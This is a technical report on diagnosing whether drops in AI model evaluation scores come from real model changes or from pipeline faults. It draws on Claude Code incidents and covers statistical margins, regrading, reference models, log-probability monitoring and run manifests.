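A simpler check might have caught the stray characters earlier. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test can detect a fault in replies that still pass an evaluation, because it counts Thai letters in English text regardless of whether the answer is right.

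### Claude Code in January 2026: two bad days and a bad month

The postmortem prompted an outside group, MarginLab, to start testing Claude Code every day. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, which quotes MarginLab's description of its method, the tracker always runs the newest release of Claude Code on a selection of tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. This is a sensible way to measure what customers get, but a change in the score could come from either the model or Claude Code itself.

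At the end of January 2026, a user of the technology forum Hacker News reported that the tracker had recorded a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. The site frontpage keeps a copy of the discussion. Many participants assumed that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model, perhaps by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Others suspected an update to Claude Code or chance. An engineer who introduced himself as Thariq from the Claude Code team then wrote that a fault had entered Claude Code's harness on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. ("Harness" here means the software that lets the model act as a coding agent, not the evaluation harness that gives it tasks.)

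The fault doesn't seem to explain the whole 4% drop. If that figure is in percentage points and the fault affected two days out of 30, a model that normally passes 58% of tasks could fail every task on both days and its monthly average would still fall by only 3.9 points.

More generous assumptions help somewhat. The fault may have affected runs on 26, 27 and 28 January. One participant also noted that the tracker's chart started on 8 January, so a "month" ending on 29 January had at most 22 days of data.

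| Days in the average | Days with the fault | Drop needed on each of those days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 60 points |
| 30 | 3 | 40 points |
| 22 | 2 | 44 points |
| 22 | 3 | 29 points |

All of these drops are at least twice the tracker's 14-point threshold for a significant daily change, and they would have appeared as a sudden drop at the end of the chart. A participant called antirez described a small, fluctuating decline, which doesn't sound like a sudden drop. A more ordinary fault that lowered scores by 10 points on each of three days would reduce a 30-day average by only one point.

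The harness fault was probably real, since the team responsible for the product reported it, but it probably explains only part of the measured decline. In his announcement, Thariq named the fault but didn't say what it did or how much it had changed the score. The rest of the drop could be due to chance, other updates to Claude Code, slow servers or a problem with the comparison.

Participants in the discussion questioned that comparison. A SWE-bench co-author, whose ​benchmark is a related coding test, understood that the tracker ran 50 tasks once a day and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Another participant thought the tracker had allowed for uncertainty in the old score but not in the new one, which would make a difference look more certain than it was. Others asked how the group had chosen the baseline. If scores were unusually high in the first days on the chart,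 later scores would look like a decline even if nothing had changed.

Participants disagreed about whether the tracker's score should include the effects of overloaded servers. The SWE-bench co-author listed overload as a source of random variation, and another participant replied that the tracker should measure exactly this kind of decline. A third, samusiam, distinguished two cases. If the provider silently sends requests to servers that give worse answers, users receive those answers, so the score should include them. If the provider refuses a request because it is overloaded, a user waits and tries again, so a test that records the refusal as a wrong answer understates the model's ability. In this report's terms, the silent rerouting is a served change and the wrongly scored refusal is a measurement artefact, although overload causes both.

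The harness fault also counts as a served change because customers used the same faulty release. When asked whether Anthropic had tests for this kind of decline, Thariq said it did, but that agent harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many different tasks. The team had since added evaluations to catch this specific fault.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026: three changes outside the model

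Within weeks, users were complaining about Claude Code again. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three product changes, while the model's weights and the API stayed the same. One change was a lower default reasoning effort, which was in place from 4 March to 7 April.

The other two had less obvious effects. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant for people who return to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it delete old reasoning at every later step of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it had done, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

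On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep replies short, including limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for most final answers. Together with other prompt changes, this made Claude's code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic again had difficulty separating the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Early on, some people blamed a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users. bcherny, who introduced himself as Boris from the Claude Code team, replied that the setting affected only the display and didn't reduce the reasoning. Users were right that the product had got worse, but the setting was not among the three causes Anthropic later identified.

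Each change escaped detection differently. Anthropic's tests did show that lower reasoning effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. A more sensitive evaluation wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was about how much quality people would give up for speed.

The bug with old reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An automated trial normally starts a new session and works without a break, so even thousands of trials might never trigger it. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test missed it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

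The bug also caused cache misses, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Providers cache recently used text so that they can process the next request at lower cost. Because Claude Code kept changing the conversation, its requests no longer matched the cached text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A team that recorded the cost of each trial might have noticed this, but only if its trials included long pauses.

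Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and seen no decline on the evaluations it chose. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation had, whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points, or how many other evaluations showed no change. If it tried many, one could show a small drop by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. Anthropic also gives no figures for the harm from the other two changes.

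An outside tracker may have missed the decline as well. On Hacker News, StanAngeloff wrote that since around mid-March he had needed more and more written instructions to keep Claude Code on course, yet the performance tracker for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 showed "Nominal". His experience isn't a controlled test, and only the lower reasoning effort was in effect in mid-March. If the tracker used the default setting, it also ran with lower effort, but a slight drop in performance could easily fall within the normal variation in results from 50 tasks a day. The tracker also couldn't have detected the bug with old reasoning unless it left sessions idle for an hour.

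Two of the changes were active at once between 26 March and 7 April, and none was active from 10 to 16 April. These dates help explain the confusion, because a user who compared one week with the next could have concluded that Claude Code was getting worse, recovering or staying the same. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

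### Mistakes in both directions

The three possible meanings of a moved score (a weights change, a served change and a measurement artefact) apply unevenly to these cases.

| Case | Common or initial belief | Best classification | Error in the evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | The model lost ability | Weights change, probably from fine-tuning, plus measurement artefacts | Exaggerated the decline |
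| Claude, August–September 2025 | Normal variation in feedback | Served change | Missed the decline |
| Claude Code, January 2026 | Anthropic weakened the model | Served change for two or three days, with the rest unexplained | Possibly exaggerated the decline |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Normal variation in feedback | Served change | Missed most of the decline at first |

In the two cases where evaluations missed a decline, users noticed it first. Still, complaints are not a reliable sign of a decline. In the January discussion, a developer of another AI product reported that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, even when all his statistics suggest otherwise. He suspected that their projects had grown more complicated or that their expectations had risen. Investigating every such complaint would waste a lot of time, but a company that dismissed them all would have missed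 the bugs of 2025.

The cases are also a biased sample. All four attracted public attention because somebody believed a popular model had declined, and few people would start a public argument over a score that rose or stayed the same. False improvements and false stability may therefore be more common than this list suggests. The LangChain result is the only clear example here of a format problem that may have looked like a large improvement, and it received far less attention than the prime-number result.

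### Why a missing run rarely becomes a public case

None of the four cases is a pure example of the problem, in which a scheduled run never executes and people mistake the resulting gap, zero or old score for a change in the model. The public evidence on scheduling faults is mostly documentation and complaints about general-purpose schedulers, such as the GitHub user's missing midnight run. It doesn't show how often these faults mislead people about AI models.

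Such cases may go unpublished for several reasons. A team that discovers a missed run can usually rerun it and delete the bad data point within an hour, so it has little reason to write a postmortem. Most nightly scores also appear only on internal dashboards, so outsiders can't ask about them. Anthropic wrote its 2025 and 2026 accounts after weeks of customer complaints about worse answers. A skipped evaluation doesn't make customers' answers worse, so nobody outside the company has a reason to complain.

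Some teams may never discover the mistake. A stale score makes the model look stable. A false drop caused by one failed run disappears the next night, and the team may conclude that the provider fixed something. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, the scheduler may have deleted its records. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that these failures are rare.

Public trackers are a more promising place to look, but a status label such as "Nominal" doesn't by itself show whether that day's run took place. Nothing suggests that MarginLab's tracker had missed a run when StanAngeloff checked it. To rule that out, he would have needed the time of the latest run and the number of tasks completed.

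In the January discussion, the developer who described his users' constant complaints also said that he had several times announced an improvement to his product, then found that the change had never reached the live system. Users had immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. He gives no numbers, and the example involves a failed deployment, not a failed evaluation. But expecting an improvement could affect a team reading a nightly chart in the same way. If engineers release a fix on Tuesday and Wednesday's score is slightly higher, they may credit the fix without checking that it was live or that Wednesday's evaluation ran.

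A missing run can also change a public score by design. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page on a site that tracks models over time, shows a combined score from several test suites. If one suite is missing or out of date, the site leaves it out and gives the others more weight. Suppose a model scores 90 in coding, 80 in reasoning and 70 in tool use, and the three suites have equal weight. The combined score is 80. If the tool-use run fails to start and its old result expires, the score rises to 85, and when the suite returns the next day it falls back to 80. The chart then shows a five-point decline on the day the pipeline recovered. (The numbers are invented, and the site's actual weights may differ.)

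Leaving out an expired result is still better than presenting it as new. The site also checks each suite's daily results separately for sustained declines, using a test that adds up small deviations until the total passes a threshold. A missing tool-use run therefore can't create a false decline in the coding results, but it can delay the discovery of a real decline in tool use. When the site published its assessment of Opus 5, the three suites had between 50 and 52 days of history. Either missed runs or different starting dates could explain the difference.

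## How can a model change be told apart from a pipeline fault?

Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks on Monday (60%) and 102 on Tuesday (51%). Both runs finished, with 200 graded answers each and no logged errors. The drop could be due to chance, the grader, the tasks' environments, the harness, the provider's servers or the model's weights. It makes sense to test these in roughly that order, because the first few tests take little effort and need no help from the provider. Each test should change only one part of the pipeline. If a team restores the old grader and moves to new machines on the same day, and the score recovers, it won't know which change helped.

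### Is the drop larger than chance?

An unchanged model gets different scores on different nights because its answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for how far apart two scores can be by chance. They use the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For 200 tasks and a true pass rate of 60%, the calculation is:

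- Standard error of one run: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 3.46 points
- Standard error of the difference between two runs: √(3.46² + 3.46²) = 4.90 points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 4.90 = 9.6 points

If nothing has changed, two independent runs will differ by less than 9.6 points about 95% of the time. Tuesday's drop of 9 points is just within this margin.

However, the calculation treats each run as having its own random sample of tasks, so one night's set could be easier than the other's. A nightly suite reuses the same 200 tasks, which removes that source of luck. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, in which the standard error is calculated from the difference between the two scores on each task. When each task is scored as pass or fail, the margin depends on how many tasks went from pass to fail (lost) and from fail to pass (gained).

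| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Drop in score | 95% margin, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 9 points | 4.0 points |
| 30 | 12 | 9 points | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 32 | 9 points | 8.8 points |

In all three rows the drop is larger than the margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the unpaired calculation suggested otherwise.

Tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails add almost no noise, but they can't reveal small changes either. Xu and Wu tested three recent GPT models on 30 random questions from each of 11 benchmarks. Only two of the 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for any of the models, compared with 21 of the 30 from a set of hard olympiad mathematics. A nightly MMLU-Pro score for these models would be steady partly because their results vary between runs on so few of its questions.

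Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise for coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories, or records of an agent's attempt at a task. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

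These results also show how much reusing the same tasks can reduce noise. With one of the scaffolds, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks on average. The formula for freshly drawn tasks gives that score a standard error of 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was only 1.0. If scores on a 200-task suite were as noisy as these agents' scores, after adjusting for the suite's smaller size, the 95% margin for the difference between two nights would be roughly 3 to 8 points.

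Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick the most likely word, didn't remove the variation. Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2% with one scaffold. Tiny numerical differences on the server can change one word, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that word. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens before their wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this also changes the behaviour being measured.

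Repeated runs are a better remedy. With typical noise, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about two runs of each version to detect a 5-point change reliably, nine to detect 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, random variation in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces that variation.

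The margin needs to be wider if the suite contains groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one text. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times the simple one. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

A team can also measure the noise in its pipeline by running the suite twice on the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan also fine-tunes models on increasing amounts of harmful advice to see how small a change his method can detect. An evaluation team could run a similar test by secretly substituting a slightly weaker model for one night.

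Even with the right margin, a team that compares every night with the one before should expect about 18 false alarms a year (5% of 365). The natural response to an alarm is to run the suite again. If the score stays low in several more runs, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If it recovers, the cause may have been chance or a temporary fault, and the new runs can't show which. Comparing Tuesday with the average of several earlier nights also helps, because Monday's score may have been high by chance.

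### Grade the stored answers again

The next test requires no new calls to the tested model. The team takes the stored answers from both nights and grades each set with both Monday's and Tuesday's version of the grader. The results might look like this:

| | Monday's grader | Tuesday's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's answers | 60% | 52% |
| Tuesday's answers | 59% | 51% |

The new grader lowers the score by 8 points on either night's answers, while Tuesday's answers score only 1 point lower than Monday's under either grader, so nearly all of the drop comes from the grader change. If both graders had scored Monday's answers at 60% and Tuesday's at 51%, the grader change would explain none of the drop.

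Sometimes the drop occurs only when both the grader and the answers change. Suppose the new grader rejects code fences, which only Tuesday's answers contain. Monday's answers score 60% with either grader, but Tuesday's answers score 59% with the old grader and 51% with the new one. Undoing either change would recover most of the lost points, so naming only one as the cause would be misleading.

Grading the same answers two ways can also show what kind of failure has become more common, as the strict and looser IFBench checks did for GPT-5.6 Sol's formatting. Xu and Wu published all their raw responses, so anyone can apply another grader without paying for new answers or worrying that the models have changed since.

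If an AI model acts as the judge, the team should have it grade Monday's answers again even if they haven't changed its settings, because the provider may have changed the judge. As Kaplan points out, a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, although the judge will still miss any change that falls entirely within its blind spots. A judge can also give the same answers different scores, so it's worth grading one set twice to see how much the score varies.

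Re-grading can only test the grader on what the team has stored. For an agent task, the team may need to store the files the agent produced, since many graders check those instead of the agent's final message. Re-grading also can't reveal a mistake that both versions of the grader share. If a new model finds a correct solution that no earlier model tried, both versions may reject it, and someone has to read the answer to notice the mistake.

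### Run the reference solutions

A team can check for a pipeline fault by building a task's environment from scratch, running a reference solution (a known correct answer) in it and grading the result. This check doesn't involve the tested model, so if a solution that passed last month fails now, the fault lies in the environment, the grader or something the solution depends on.

Buchanan and colleagues ended up relying on this test to look for task drift (breakage caused by outside changes) in Terminal-Bench. They had first asked AI models to inspect the tasks and classify any defects, and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models agreed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

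| Auditors | What they had to decide | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.4 | Main type of defect, if any | 0.80 |
| Three cheaper models | Whether the task had a defect | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| Three cheaper models | Whether instructions and grader disagreed | 0.60 |
| Three cheaper models | Whether the environment was at fault | 0.59 |
| Three cheaper models | Whether the task had drifted | 0.21 to 0.41 |

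The cheaper auditors agreed least about drift, probably because it is hard to see in a task's files. An instruction to install a package looks the same whether or not the package still exists, but running the instruction shows whether it does. The two expensive auditors agreed more, but that doesn't prove they were right, since two models can make the same mistake. The whole audit process had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, measured against the tasks that human maintainers finally repaired. That would mean it flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair.

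A reference solution costs very little to run because it doesn't call a model, so a team can test all 200 tasks every night. For the same reason, a pass doesn't rule out an API fault, and it is only weak evidence that the harness reads the model's replies correctly. A short script may also need much less time and memory than an agent that has to explore, so the solution can pass on a machine where most agents would run out of memory.

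A failure doesn't prove that the fault lowered the model's score either. The agent may have worked around it, as many agents apparently did on the drifted Terminal-Bench tasks. To connect the fault to the drop, the team needs to check whether the broken tasks are the ones the model stopped passing on Tuesday.

Tests of the grader should also include an answer known to be wrong, because a grader that accepts wrong answers, as the one for overfull-hbox did, can still accept a correct one. An empty answer that passes is clear evidence of this fault.

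### Run a reference model

A reference model goes through the same pipeline as the tested model, but its weights and settings never change. If its score falls, something in the shared pipeline has probably changed. In this example, both models fall between Monday and Tuesday:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 60% | 51% | −9 points |
| Reference model | 55% | 47% | −8 points |
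| Left to explain | | | −1 point |

The subtraction is valid only if the reference model is unchanged and the fault lowered both models' scores by the same number of points. If so, the fault accounts for 8 of the 9 points the tested model lost, and only 1 point could come from a change in the model.

That remaining point is very uncertain because it is calculated from four noisy scores. Its 95% margin is about 14 points by the unpaired formula, and would still be about 9 with the typical noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The model may therefore be unchanged, or it may have become several points worse on the same night. The evidence for a shared fault is stronger, since the two models fell by 8.5 points on average and the unpaired margin for that average is about 7 points.

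A fault rarely lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Suppose the harness cut off 15% of all replies at random and the grader marked them wrong. The tested model would fall from 60% to 51%, and the reference model from 55% to about 47%. These are the scores in the table, so the fault could explain the tested model's entire drop, including the one point left after subtracting the reference model's drop. If the reference model normally scored only 20%, it would lose just 3 points, and subtracting those from the tested model's 9-point drop would wrongly attribute 6 points to a change in the model. A reference model should therefore have a similar pass rate to the tested one.

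The subtraction fails completely when a fault affects only one of the models. Suppose the tested model runs in Claude Code, which crashed without the procps tools, and the reference model runs in a scaffold that doesn't need them. If procps is missing, only the tested model's score will drop, and after the subtraction the whole drop will look like a change in the model. A slow API has a similar effect if one agent usually finishes early and the other is often close to the time limit.

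Even two strong models can react differently to the same pipeline change. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 defective tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by over 7 points more than the trend across all 19 agents predicted, while Codex with GPT-5.4 did worse than the trend. Comparing these two agents before and after the repairs would have suggested that one of the models had changed.

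The safest reference model runs in the same scaffold, on the same machines and at the same time as the tested model, with its weights stored on the team's own servers. But a model on the team's servers can't reveal a fault in the provider's API. The team could add another model from the same provider to detect such faults, though the provider might change that model.

If the tested model's score falls and the reference model's doesn't, the shared parts of the pipeline are probably fine. The drop could then come from the tested model's weights, how the provider serves it, or a part of the pipeline that runs only for this model, such as the rule that extracts its answers.

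### Call the model without the harness

To test the harness, an engineer can resend the requests for some of the lost tasks to the API with a short script that saves each reply before other software handles it. If the new replies are complete and correct, but the harness stored empty or shortened ones for the same tasks, the harness is at fault. If the new replies are as bad as the stored ones, the code that handles replies is probably not the cause.

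It helps to send each request twice, once exactly as the harness sent it and once with only the prompt and the essential settings. The simpler version is needed because an exact copy will reproduce any fault in the request itself, like the stop instruction that cut off Qwen3.6. If the simpler request gets a good answer, the engineer can put the settings back one at a time until the answer goes wrong.

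A direct call may also succeed because the provider has fixed a temporary problem since the nightly run. Running the harness and the script at the same time avoids this ambiguity. If both do well at 10:00 after the harness did badly at 02:00, the cause may depend on the time of day.

For agents, the script needs a scaffold, and changing it can affect the score far more than most faults do. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. A low score in a new scaffold is therefore not evidence that the model has got worse. The team needs a score in that scaffold from before the drop for comparison.

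If the model still does badly outside the harness, the team needs to find out whether the provider changed the weights or only the way it serves them. Testing the same model version through another company's cloud service can help. If it performs well there but badly through the provider's own API, the likely cause is how the provider serves it, as in the Claude misrouting of 2025. For an open-weight model, the team can download the weights and run them itself. If its own copy still scores 60% with the same settings, the published weights are fine, and the provider has changed something about its service, possibly including which weights it uses.

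It may be impossible to tell a model change from a pipeline fault when a closed model can be reached by only one route. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that new weights, a new safety policy, a change to the serving system and ordinary randomness can all look the same from outside. They tested several Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. A database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs, chance could easily have produced the same result.

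### Check the model without scoring any tasks

All of these tests depend on tasks and graders, but evaluators can also monitor a model's outputs directly. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These carry more information than the token alone, because they can shift slightly even when the most likely token stays the same.

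*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the candidate tokens. These values vary a little between identical requests, because the servers process other customers' requests at the same time and may use different hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests in an earlier period and again in a later one. It then takes the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and its statistic is the mean of these differences. For example, if three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 after, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the statistic is 0.2.

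A permutation test shows whether the difference between the two periods is more than noise. The researchers mix the replies from both periods, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the statistic for the real split should be typical of those for the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the real split's.

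To measure the method's accuracy, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods, one that uses 100 algebra questions from MMLU and one that compares the wording of longer replies. In the table, AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

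| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking is far cheaper than the algebra questions, but its small lead in overall accuracy is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap widely. It also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed a deletion of about 6%.

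Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (a provider's offer of a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that customers might have expected to stay the same. This is a good reason not to use a third party's hosted copy of an open-weight model as a fixed reference. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

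A detected change doesn't show whether the provider replaced the weights or changed the serving software. Log-probabilities depend on the weights, but also on any hidden instructions, the precision of the calculations and the chips that perform them. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens, and probably not new weights or hardware. The researchers don't try to separate these causes, because any of them can affect customers.

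The method can detect even a single step of further training, which may have no measurable effect on the score for the 200 tasks. It is most useful when the log-probabilities shift at about the same time as the score. A grader or a container can't alter the reply to "x", so such a shift means the provider probably changed something, although a pipeline fault could also have occurred on the same night.

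If the log-probabilities stay the same while the score falls, a pipeline fault becomes more likely, but the method can miss some real changes. The provider might have changed the maximum reply length, for example, which needn't affect the first token. A provider fault that affects few requests is also hard to catch. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, as in the early weeks of the Claude misrouting, a day of hourly requests would have only about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one.

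Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts where two tokens are almost tied for most likely, so that the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other even at the lowest temperature. A small change to the model can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing. The method finds these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. The researchers tested it on 131 endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's output, but it can't identify the cause of a change either.

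These monitors are also scheduled jobs and can break like any other. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests to its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter to set their maximum output to 16 tokens or more, so the tracker's one-token requests there returned errors. A team that recorded only detected changes would have seen none from then on and might have concluded that the models were stable.

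### Compare the tasks one by one

The total score shows only the balance of gains and losses. Xu and Wu asked every question 50 times, so they could estimate a pass rate for each one. They called a change reliable if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions and moved the pass rate by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17 of the 100 questions and reliably worse on six. Reliable gains and losses occurred together in all nine comparisons, whether the total rose or fell. When they randomly shuffled the answers between versions, their procedure almost never found a reliable change, so noise is unlikely to explain this pattern.

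Counting how many tasks change from pass to fail, and how many from fail to pass, can help tell a model change from a pipeline fault. Suppose the 200-task suite normally has about 12 of each from one night to the next. If the score falls by 9 percentage points on Tuesday, that could be 30 new failures and 12 new passes, or 50 new failures and 32 new passes. In the first case only the failures have increased, as they would after a crash or cut-off replies. In the second case both have increased, so the model is probably giving different answers, some better and some worse.

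The pattern is only a clue, because a new model can be worse in just one respect, such as formatting, and a pipeline change can produce gains, such as by giving containers more memory. It helps to look at what the newly failing tasks have in common. If most ran on one machine or within the same half hour, a pipeline fault is likely, and rerunning them elsewhere will test this. If most need the same tool, running the reference solutions for those tasks should show whether the tool still works. Failures across many machines and hours, all in tasks that involve long calculations, would point more towards the model.

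A single trial per task is weak evidence about any particular task. Xu and Wu picked one random trial per question from each model to simulate an ordinary one-run comparison. In 175 cases the older model's answer was right and the newer one's was wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable declines. The same trials missed more than half of the 202 reliable declines in the full data. To find out which tasks a model really does worse on after a change, a team needs repeated trials from before and after it. The team has to run the earlier trials before the change, because the old version may not be available afterwards.

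Item-level comparison is also useful when the score hasn't moved, because large gains and losses can cancel out. But some changes in the weights may not show in the answers. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. Its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew when reasoning was switched off. This was a small model in a deliberate experiment, but it shows that a flat score under one setting can't prove the weights are the same.

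### Symptoms and tests

The table lists common symptoms with the test most likely to settle the cause.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The score moves by less than the paired margin | Chance, or a change too small for one run to show | Run the suite several more times |
| The score falls for one night and recovers | Chance, an outage, or a temporary served change | Read that night's transcripts and compare the lost tasks' machines and times |
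| Monday's stored answers score lower when graded again | A changed grader or judge | Grade both nights' answers with both versions |
| A few tasks go from usually passing to never passing | A missing package, a changed website or a new grading rule | Run the reference solutions for those tasks |
| A task suddenly passes for every model | A grader that accepts anything | Submit an answer known to be wrong |
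| The tested and reference models both fall | A fault in the shared machines, harness or grader | Restore one component at a time and rerun both models |
| Only the tested model falls | New weights, a served change, or a harness that can't handle its replies | Send the same requests without the harness |
| Direct replies are good but stored ones are empty or cut off | A fault in the harness or its settings | Restore the settings one at a time |
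| Log-probabilities shift when the score falls | New weights or a served change | Try the same version through another route, or ask the provider |
| Log-probabilities stay the same when the score falls | A pipeline fault, or a served change that one short prompt can't reveal | Run a reference model, then send the suite's own prompts directly |
| Many more tasks than usual are both lost and gained | New weights or a served change | Repeat the affected tasks and compare them with stored trials of the old version |

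## How can a team confirm that a run executed before reading its score?

Regrading answers and running reference models are only useful if the run took place and finished. If the newest point on the chart comes from last week, or from only 40 of the 200 trials, those tests will waste a morning. If every run leaves a good record, checking for these problems first takes minutes, and a program can do it before the score reaches the chart. A run that left no record is harder to notice.

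### The run manifest

A run manifest records what a run was meant to do and what it did. The table shows what one might contain after a normal nightly run of the 200-task suite.

| Entry | Example | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | nightly-2026-10-06-a | Files from two runs in one folder |
| Scheduled, start and finish times | 02:00, 02:01 and 03:04 UTC | A late run or a backfill |
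| Planned trials, with a list of tasks | 200 | A run that lost tasks before it began |
| Valid outcomes | 198 | A partial run |
| Errors and retries, by type | 2 connection errors, 9 retries | An outage that the retries would hide |
| Model requested, and version reported with each reply | The same version 198 times | An alias that moved during the run |
| Versions of the harness, grader, tasks and container images | One exact version of each | A step in the chart that follows an update |
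| Tokens used | 1.6 million output tokens | Cached, empty or cut-off replies |
| Transcripts | 200 files with timestamps | An old result under a new date |

The harness should write the planned half of the manifest before the first trial starts. If the operating system then kills the run, the manifest will have a start time but no finish time, which is evidence of a crash. The planned number should come from a fixed list of tasks, not from the tasks the harness loaded. Otherwise, a download that stops after 150 tasks produces a run with 150 out of 150 outcomes, which looks complete.

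Every trial should carry the run identifier too. A rerun needs its own identifier, even if it fills the same slot in the schedule, so that nobody mixes up the two sets of answers.

Token use is an easy check on the other entries. In the SecEval case, the harness stored Azure's error messages as answers, so a count of answers would have looked complete, but a token total near zero would have exposed the fault. The provider's usage records are better evidence than the harness's token count, because a harness that reuses cached replies may also copy their old token counts.

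Transcripts are the most useful evidence because they record the time of each call and what the model wrote, so a team can also use them to spot a stale score.

### Why a success code or a file is not enough

Many schedulers keep only an exit code, and as earlier examples showed, a failed or empty run can still exit with code 0.

The status field in Inspect's logs is more informative, but its meaning depends on the error limit. The same run can end as a failure under the default setting and as a "success" under a 10% limit. If a team has its own completion rule, setting Inspect's limit somewhat higher than that rule allows lets the run finish so the team can count what is missing. Some limit is still useful because it stops the run during a full outage. A log still marked "started" long after the run should have ended suggests that the process was killed.

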